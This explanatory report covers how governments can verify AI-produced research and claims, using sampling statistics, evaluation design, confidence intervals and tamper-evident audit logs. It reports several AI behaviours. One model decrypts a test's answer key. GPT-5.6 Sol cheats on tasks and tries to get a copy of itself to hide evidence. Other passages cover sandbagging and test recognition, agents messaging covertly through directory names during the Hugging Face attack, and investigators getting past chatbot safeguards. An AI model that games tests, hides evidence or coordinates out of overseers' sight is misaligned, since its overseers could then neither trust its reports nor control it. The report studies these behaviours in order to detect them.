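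Nobody can rate a model's influence without knowing where the authors used it. Baser found three disclosures of AI use in 1,391 documents from health technology assessment, the process by which health systems decide which treatments are worth paying for. Survey estimates of actual use range from 25% to 81%. Baser adds that disclosure forms cover whether AI wrote the text, but reviewers need to know whether it selected the evidence, defined the patient group or wrote the code, and whether the recommendation would change without it. The ministry could ask the flood agent's operator the same questions.

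The guidance also leaves out drug discovery and office tasks such as drafting, as long as these do not affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of a study. That condition is easy to overlook when the documents being drafted determine how a drug is made. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes a warning letter the FDA sent in April 2026 to a manufacturer that had used AI to write its drug specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When inspectors found gaps in how the company had validated its process, its representatives reportedly said the AI had never flagged the requirement.

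### How many of the rest to check

The vial manufacturer relies on a sample, and the ministry can do the same for claims too minor to check one by one. Suppose a share f of the items is bad. One item picked at random is good with probability 1 − f, so k random picks are all good with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one bad item is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of the claims in a report are bad, ten random checks will find at least one of them only 40% of the time. Fifty-nine checks will find one 95% of the time, since the chance that all 59 claims are good is 0.95^59, or about 0.048. A verifier who checks 59 random claims and finds nothing wrong can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% are bad.

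Stronger assurance quickly requires many more checks. To support the conclusion that under 1% of claims are bad, the verifier needs to check 299 claims and find none bad. For under 0.1%, the verifier needs to check nearly 3,000. Dividing three by the share gives roughly the number of checks needed. The length of the report hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, in which case the chance of catching a bad claim is somewhat higher than the formula gives.

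If one of the 59 checks fails, the verifier can conclude only that fewer than about 8% of the claims are bad. To allow for one failure and still conclude that fewer than 5% are bad, the verifier must plan 93 checks from the start. If the verifier instead adds checks after a failure until the total looks acceptable, the actual confidence is lower than stated.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a bad item. If it detects only half of them, 119 clean checks are needed instead of 59, so anyone who uses automated screening needs to know its error rate. A sample is evidence only about the kinds of error the check can detect. If 59 numbers match the execution log, that is good evidence against invented figures, but all 59 would match even if the agent had fed the method rainfall data from after the flood began.

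Random checks are poor at finding a single decisive error. Suppose the flood report contains 200 claims and only one is false, the claim that the comparison used the ministry's present method. A random sample of 59 claims has about a 30% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to check 190 claims. A verifier who missed it could still truthfully report that fewer than 5% of the claims were bad, even though the recommendation would be worthless. The ministry should therefore check every claim near the top of its ranking and sample only the rest. The sample can still reveal general carelessness and may catch a claim that the ministry ranked too low.

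The verifier must draw the sample after the author has handed in the work. An author who knows which claims the verifier will check can take care over those and neglect the others, and the sample then provides no evidence about the rest. Before the draw, the author should submit a fixed version of the work and the evidence for every claim. Otherwise, the author could gather or invent evidence only for the claims drawn. The verifier can then pick the claims using a number that neither side could predict or influence, such as the result of a public lottery held after the deadline.

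### When submissions outrun the checkers

All this assumes that the verifier can keep up with the incoming work. Software companies have already struggled to do so in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that "the vast majority" of these automated submissions "are not valid". Google will still take reports about the software supply chain and deal with those already in its queue, according to a post reproduced in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but gave no date for reopening.

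In March, CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported Google's complaint that many AI-generated reports contained hallucinated steps for triggering a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security. Google began to require stronger proof for some tiers of the programme. It still paused intake six months later, so the requirement was not enough, at least in that limited form. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had closed their own bounty in January after receiving seven AI-generated submissions within sixteen hours.

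AI does find real software flaws. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google spent much of 2026 praising AI for finding them. TechRadar reports that the number of flaws Microsoft fixed in its monthly update rose from 79 in March to 966 in September, and attributes much of the increase to AI.

A team can receive more reports of real flaws and still find fewer of them, because it can't check every report. A team that can examine 100 reports a month will find all 20 valid ones if it receives only 100. If it receives 1,000, of which 50 are valid, and picks 100 at random, it will find only about five. Closing the reporting programme would save the team's time, but it would lose all 50 valid reports.

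An organisation can discourage careless reports by requiring a deposit d that the sender loses if the report is invalid. If a report costs almost nothing to write and earns a reward R if valid, sending it is profitable on average when its chance of being valid exceeds d/(R + d). With a reward of $1,000, a $50 deposit discourages only reports with less than about a 5% chance of being valid, and raising that threshold to 50% requires a $1,000 deposit. Deposits that large would drive away honest people with little money. They would also give the organisation a reason to reject valid reports unless someone else decides disputes.

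A cap on submissions per person makes senders choose their best work without charging them. But it restricts the most productive honest researchers along with the careless ones, and anyone who can open a second account can evade it. A cap would work better for a ministry that deals with a few known contractors than for a bounty open to anyone online.

**Requiring evidence with the submission** moves work from the checker to the sender, but only if the evidence takes less work to check than the original claim. Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* lists two kinds of proof that Google asked for in March. One was a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, an automated service that feeds programs unusual inputs to make them fail, which a machine can confirm. The other was a merged patch, a repair that the software's maintainers have already accepted, which passes much of the checking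 on to them. The maintainers would have a lot to check, because in a test by the security company 1Password, cited by TechRadar, 49.3% of AI-written patches left open at least one known way to exploit the flaw.

**Automated screening.** A program can read every submitted report at once for very little money, which no human team can match. But rejecting a valid report may leave a flaw unrepaired, and senders can revise their reports until they pass. It is safer to use the program to rank reports for human readers, and to have people check a random sample of those ranked lowest.

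Funding more checkers also helps. In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies together pledged $12.5 million for open-source security, partly to help maintainers cope with such reports. But extra staff alone are unlikely to keep up as long as senders can produce another report with almost no effort.

A ministry that commissions research can use the contract to require executable evidence and limit the number of studies. A drug regulator has less freedom because it cannot stop accepting applications the way Google stopped accepting bug reports. It needs evidence requirements in place before submissions surge, and the FDA's requirements are still in draft.

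## Testing what an AI system can do and how it behaves

Some of the claims a government most needs to check are about what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and checking them requires running the system. Tests of ability measure the system's best performance, while tests of behaviour examine what it does in ordinary use, including things nobody asked for. A short test of behaviour could easily miss a rare failure, such as an agent inventing a citation once in a thousand reports.

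Evaluators test what a system can do and how it behaves in much the same way. They state the claim to be tested, choose relevant tasks, give the system the tools and time it needs, run it, and score the runs. They then work out how uncertain the score is and state what the result does not cover.

### From a claim to a set of tasks

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to assess whether using the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a contest in AI engineering and a set of conceptual arguments. It stated that it had not checked whether Anthropic complied with its own safety thresholds, or whether the model had any particular alignment properties (roughly, whether its aims match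 what its developers intended). Because METR stated these limits, an official can see that the tests don't show whether the model is honest.

A task tests a claim only if the result could change a reasonable person's mind about it. For example, failing a biology quiz, even when evaluators do all they can to help the system pass, supports the claim that the system cannot help anyone design a pathogen. The claim may still be true if the system passes, because textbook knowledge does not guarantee practical skill in a laboratory.

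Evaluators also tend to choose tasks that a computer can score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) consist of well-defined, self-contained problems, while real work depends on other people and has goals that can change partway through. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

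In the flood study, a high coding score is some evidence that the agent can write a working program, but little evidence that it will choose the right forecast to compare with. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a research task AI can handle in practice. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal use. Outsiders cannot easily check this data, though the companies have little obvious reason to make their systems look worse than they are.

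### Drawing out the full ability

A test may find no dangerous ability because the evaluators did not try hard enough. If the claim is about what a malicious user could do with the model, evaluators should test the model with its safety filters off and with the tools a capable user would have. They also need a large enough budget, which they usually measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

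The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps, which run from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes ten runs by this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, each with up to 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens could probably get further than the model did in AISI's test.

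AISI sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens on a separate collection of shorter hacking tasks to make models easier to compare over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can no longer tell how their abilities differ. But the limited score can understate what a model can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt too when the limit was removed. A government that wants to know how dangerous a model is today should therefore not rely on the limited score.

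The number of attempts also matters, because the chance of at least one success grows with each independent attempt, just as the chance of finding a bad claim grows with each random check. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five attempts and 97% in ten. This is the relevant figure for an attacker who can try again without being caught. The ministry, however, wants every flood study to be right. An agent that gets each study right 80% of the time has only a 41% chance of getting four in a row right.

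Drawing out a model's abilities takes time that evaluators often don't have. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but got four. A standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

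### What ten runs can establish

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of its ten runs. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in six of ten. The newer version may be better at this task, or the difference may be due to chance.

A confidence interval shows how much luck could have affected a result. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true success rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For small numbers of runs, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If a share p of n runs succeeded, its two ends are

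[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For three successes in ten, the middle of the range is 35.6% and it extends 24.8 percentage points each way.

| Successes | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22–40% |

The first row shows that a system failing all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of one in four, so ten failures are not enough to report that it "cannot" do the task. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an absurd interval here of exactly 0% to 0%.

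The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the versions were equally good and the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. The runs alone are therefore not enough to establish that the newer version is better or that the two are equal. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

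AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger. In three of ten attempts, that version finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

Anyone who quotes a test result should name the exact version of the AI system tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that sceptics of Anthropic's claims called GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. On a hacking test called The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished three of ten runs, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview and half as many as the newer version.

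Counting only finished runs misses the progress models can make long before any of them finishes. The earlier version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. These averages can also mislead, because the steps are not equally hard and a model stuck on one may never reach the next. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

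The interval also accounts only for random variation between runs. All ten runs took place on one network, and another thousand there would give a precise success rate only for that network. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

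### Combining many tasks into one number

To avoid depending on one task, METR and AISI run each model on many tasks and calculate a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes with a stated probability. METR fits a falling curve to the results. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human needs for the task and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A demand for greater reliability shortens the horizon considerably. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% horizon.

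AISI gives a careful example of how to report a test result. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's own. Shortening this to "the model has a 16-minute time horizon" leaves out the token budget, the success rate and the kind of task.

If a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to fix the curve's position, so the results set a fairly good lower limit on h but hardly any upper limit. METR, for example, estimated h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few people have completed them under timed conditions, so some of the human times are experts' guesses.

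The estimate also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. A regulator that writes a number of hours into a rule should therefore also specify the tasks.

### The covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies behind them. It wanted to know whether someone could use commercial AI to plan an attack. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. At first, all four refused requests, removed information or suspended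 an account. Investigators got past each one's safeguards and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours.

GAO checked the plans by consulting experts, doing its own research and visiting sites, and found them largely viable, though they contained mistakes. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions roads in the wrong place and walls that would have hidden a target from view. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that GAO did not test every instruction and altered some checks for safety. GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack but did not determine whether the attack would succeed.

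All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic also raised a strong objection to the design. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) explains that GAO had no comparison without AI, so it could not measure "uplift", the amount a system adds to what a person could already do. GAO agreed that such a comparison would have value, but replied that it had not set out to measure how much faster AI makes the planning. To measure uplift, GAO could have randomly assigned people to work with a chatbot or with only an ordinary search engine, then had experts grade the plans without knowing which group had written them.

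OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. This is closely related to Anthropic's point, since a skilled investigator can turn mediocre material into a good plan. GAO replied by pointing to its description of its methods. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it applied different moderation to paid American accounts, the kind GAO had used, because it considers them less risky than free or foreign ones.

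GAO agreed with Anthropic that its trials were too few for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the chatbots. If a chatbot fails its only test, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 21% to 100%. The two scenarios also differed in difficulty, so even a large difference between chatbots might have come from the scenarios.

But if a company says that its safeguards prevent this kind of misuse, a single documented case is enough to show that they do not always do so. A single failed attempt would have shown much less. GAO's design was sensible in this respect, because GAO asked whether misuse was possible, not how often it occurs.

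Each test also took sustained effort. GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one company, whose representatives classed about a third of the responses as harmless, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something safer. A company that reports a 99% refusal rate has not shown that a persistent user will fail. If 300 independent requests each had a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. Requests in a real conversation are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

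An investigator needs repeated trials to measure how often a system behaves a certain way. *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots using accounts for 13-year-olds. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%. If each chatbot gave about 70 responses, the confidence interval around 97% is roughly 90 to 99%, or somewhat wider if many responses came from similar prompts. That is precise enough to distinguish the best systems from the worst. The two investigations are compatible because Claude can discourage most users who ask directly and still fail against a skilled investigator who has 12 hours.

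OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company had verified this result. Even if OpenAI reported it accurately, replaying old requests is a weak test, because someone who was refused would try something else. A second covert round of testing would be better evidence of improvement. GAO had good reason to withhold its prompts from the public, but Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the findings, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO could share those details confidentially with each company without helping attackers.

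### Faulty tasks and known answers

Faulty tests can make an AI system score lower than it should. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programming, contains 500 real problems from open-source software. The system writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

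That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a system that solved every problem correctly in its own way might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass even a faulty test, because the test accepts that one solution. A very high score on a benchmark like this can therefore be a reason to suspect memorization.

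OpenAI checked only problems that models were failing, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the other 362 problems, where models usually pass and nobody has a reason to look for errors. An auditor should check a random sample of the passes as well.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard math problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. Specialists had written the problems, and checking each answer takes expertise. Scores from before and after the correction cannot be compared, even for the same model.

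Evaluators can reduce the risk that a model saw the answers in training by keeping problems private, writing new ones after training ends, or checking whether the score falls when they change the names and numbers. None of these helps if the model finds the answers during the test. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* summarises a case in which the model worked on 1,266 problems. In nine, it came across answers that had leaked publicly. In two others, it worked out that it was being tested, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key. One of these searches used 40.5 million tokens.

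Eleven tainted problems out of 1,266 change the score by at most 0.9 percentage points, so the effect here was small. Unintended solutions were more common with several agents (0.87%) than with one (0.24%). If both setups faced the same problems, that is about 11 cases against 3. A difference that large could occasionally arise by chance, but the proposed explanation, that several agents use more tokens and have more opportunities to find a leak, is plausible.

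### Cheating and the three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

A system can also get a good score by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

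METR could score these attempts in three ways, and the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on the choice.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which is the most natural way to measure what the model achieved within the rules. This may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out is less neutral than it sounds because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can obtain a passing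 score by any means, which is useful to know about an agent someone plans to leave unsupervised, but it doesn't measure the length of software task the model can complete.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It would be better to fix the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, or to state the rules more explicitly and see whether cheating declines. METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so rewording them could change the rate even if the loopholes remain.

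METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion may well be right, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. But part of METR's evidence came from OpenAI, so the verification was only partly independent. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

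### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell when it is being tested. It is a problem if the system behaves differently during tests, for example by following rules that it would break in use or by hiding an ability.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. NPR reports that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of AI models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching. His warning deserves attention because he works at OpenAI, but he was giving his judgment rather than reporting a measurement.

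The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it records of tests and of ordinary use and ask which are tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This shows that a model can recognise a test when asked to look for one, but it may not do so while working on something else.

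Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. This takes little work, but the count is a minimum because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Neither method shows whether awareness changes behaviour. To find that out, evaluators need to run two versions of the same task that differ only in how much they look like a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 500 runs of the obvious test and in 30 of 500 runs of the realistic version. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 6.4, so a verifier who ran only the obvious test would have underestimated the problem.

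Testing for deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, requires a similar comparison. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models multiplication problems along with a document about what would happen after the test. In one version, the document said that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model that scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34% in this version and 99% when a high score had good consequences. Because the document gave the model an explicit reason to underperform, the result shows that such a model could do so on purpose, but not how often models do so without such a prompt.

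Comparing scores works only if the evaluator can guess the motive and remove it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at AISI and elsewhere tested a harder case. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Tests based only on the models' answers failed because the models hiding their abilities convincingly imitated a weaker model.

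Access to the models' internals helped in two ways. Examining activations was more promising than studying answers, but still not dependable. Training was more effective, and a single worked example of the task was enough to bring out the full performance of the models that were hiding their ability. The same training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A verifier who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was hiding its ability, because the score after training is the better guide either way.

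Researchers can also use activations to test whether evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior. They look for a pattern that is stronger when the model reads a test than when it reads an ordinary request, then suppress that pattern while the model works. If the model breaks more rules with the pattern suppressed, it was probably behaving better because it recognized the test. Suppression can also damage the model's general thinking, so the researchers should check that suppressing an unrelated pattern by the same amount does not have the same effect. This experiment requires access to the model's activations, so an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot run it.

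METR found it reassuring that people had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct. OpenAI's monitoring had recorded the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and OpenAI shared these incidents with METR. If a later model misbehaves much less in tests, its developers may have fixed the problem, or the model may have become better at avoiding detection. METR says evaluators cannot determine which from a pre-release test without deep access to the company's internal systems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more optimistic about current models. He told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that they do not game their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal, but he warned that results may not generalize far beyond the settings in which evaluators obtained them.

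## Records that an outside party can rely on

METR had to look at what GPT-5.6 Sol did during each attempt to catch it cheating, because its final answers would have passed. The ministry needs the same kind of record for its flood study. An audit trail is a set of records complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct what a system did. For a research agent, it should contain at least the following.

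| Record | What the ministry could find out from it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether the operator changed models partway through |
| Instructions, including the operator's standing ones | Whether someone told the agent to find an improvement |
| Tool calls and what they returned | Which commands the agent ran |
| Code, as it stood at each run | Whether the method used rainfall data from after the flood began |
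| Data versions | Whether any floods disappeared between the first run and the last |
| Random seeds | Whether a rerun should give exactly the same 12% |
| Outputs of every run | Which run produced the 12% |
| Failed and abandoned runs | How many variants the agent tried before the winner |
| Human interventions | Whether a person picked the winner or rewrote the conclusion |
| Times | Whether the agent chose the comparison before or after seeing results |

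Ding and colleagues point to the "Robot Scientist", a system that ran yeast genetics experiments two decades ago and logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. Many of today's research agents record less, even though most of their work happens on a computer and would be easy to log.

### Making changes visible

If the operator hands over the trail a year after the study, the ministry cannot tell by reading it whether anyone has edited it since. A few cryptographic tools, used together, can make later edits visible.

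The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the ministry received the hash of the flood data on the day of the run, it can hash the file it gets a year later and compare the two hashes.

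A log grows entry by entry, so the operator can link the entries in a hash chain. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n).

If someone alters entry 40, h₄₀ changes and so does every later hash. Removing an entry from the middle also breaks the chain. Cutting entries off the end doesn't break it, so the cut can go undetected unless someone else knows how long the chain was. Whoever controls the log can also alter entry 40 and recompute the rest of the chain.

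The operator signs the latest hash with a private key, which ties the chain to the operator. Anyone with the matching public key can check the digital signature. An outsider without the private key can't forge the log, and the operator can't easily deny having issued it. But the operator can still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

To prevent that, someone other than the operator has to hold the latest hash. Every hour, the operator could send it to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. The service learns almost nothing about the log, because nobody can work back from the hash to the contents. Any later change to an earlier entry produces a hash that no longer matches the timestamped one. The operator could still rewrite entries added since the last timestamp, so the interval should be short. The timestamp proves that the entries existed by a certain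 time, but they could be older.

Checking one old entry against a chain means recomputing all the later links. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. With four entries,

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)),

where h₁ to h₄ are now the separate hashes of the four entries. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator shows the ministry entry 3, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The ministry hashes entry 3, combines the result with h₄, combines that with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the outcome with the root it already holds. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so 20 hashes (640 bytes) are enough to prove that one entry is among a million. The ministry doesn't need to see any of the others.

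A short entry such as "yes" needs random characters added before hashing. Otherwise anyone who saw its hash could guess the entry and confirm the guess by hashing it.

### What a sealed log leaves open

These tools reveal changes made after the deposit, but not whether the log was complete or true to begin with. Every hash will still match if the flood agent tries forty variants on another computer and logs only the winner, or if a program records a result it never computed.

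The ministry can narrow both gaps. It can require the operator to register and number each run before it starts, so that a missing number shows that a run was discarded. It can also compare the log with records the operator does not control, such as the cloud provider's bill, which should be much larger for forty runs than for one. The recording software should run where the agent can't access it, since an agent that controls its own recorder can deceive the operator as well as the ministry. Hardware attestation can add evidence about which program ran.

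### Standards and legal duties

A common format saves an auditor from decoding each operator's private system. The best-known one for provenance is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It describes history in terms of entities (such as a dataset or a figure), activities (such as a computer run) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). In the flood study, the 12% would be an entity that a particular run generated. The research agent carried out that run on behalf of its operator, using one version of the data and one version of the code. A program can follow these links from the 12% back to the data.

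Packaging formats keep files and their descriptions together. BagIt puts files in a folder with a list of their hashes, so that a recipient can detect missing or damaged ones. RO-Crate adds a machine-readable description of the data, code and people involved, and has an extension for recording individual runs. None of these formats guarantees that a record is true, because an operator can write a false history in valid PROV. The harder problem is getting agents to produce a full history. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, includes provenance among its five measures of scientific credibility and lists tracking it among the field's persistent difficulties.

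Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems operate. Both the providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask providers for access. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

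The duties would do little to help the ministry. An agent that writes a flood study probably doesn't count as high-risk. Article 12 doesn't require hashes or a copy held by an outsider, and six months is far too short a time to keep the records of a study that determines the height of a flood wall. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the Act's separate rules on reporting serious incidents may also not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of that attack.

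### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of that attack is the fullest published attempt to establish from records what a large group of AI agents did. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they discovered they could leave each other messages in directory names on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied their software packages.

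*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on two collections of records. One held over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. The other held about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, each recording the actions and written reasoning from a single agent run.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript, though OpenAI later traced three more. They reported the gap, and OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board.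 In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators linked 99 to an agent in the enlarged collection and found the exact action behind 93.

They concluded that these agents accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That figure is slightly too confident if it rests on the sample alone, since the 95% Wilson interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%. But the method is excellent, and any auditor with two overlapping sets of records can use it.

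The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators took known times from moments when an agent saw a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Their times for major steps in the attack are within a few minutes of those in the event table in OpenAI's technical report. This match is only partly independent confirmation, because the investigators took some technical details from OpenAI's timeline.

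A record can give an exact time and still leave unclear what happened. OpenAI dates the first write to the new message board to 16:01 UTC on July 8. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that spent about seven hours creating test directories before it posted its first real message at around 23:00. Both accounts may describe the same first directory, which OpenAI counted as a message and Wijk and colleagues counted as a test.

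### Entries that were false from the start

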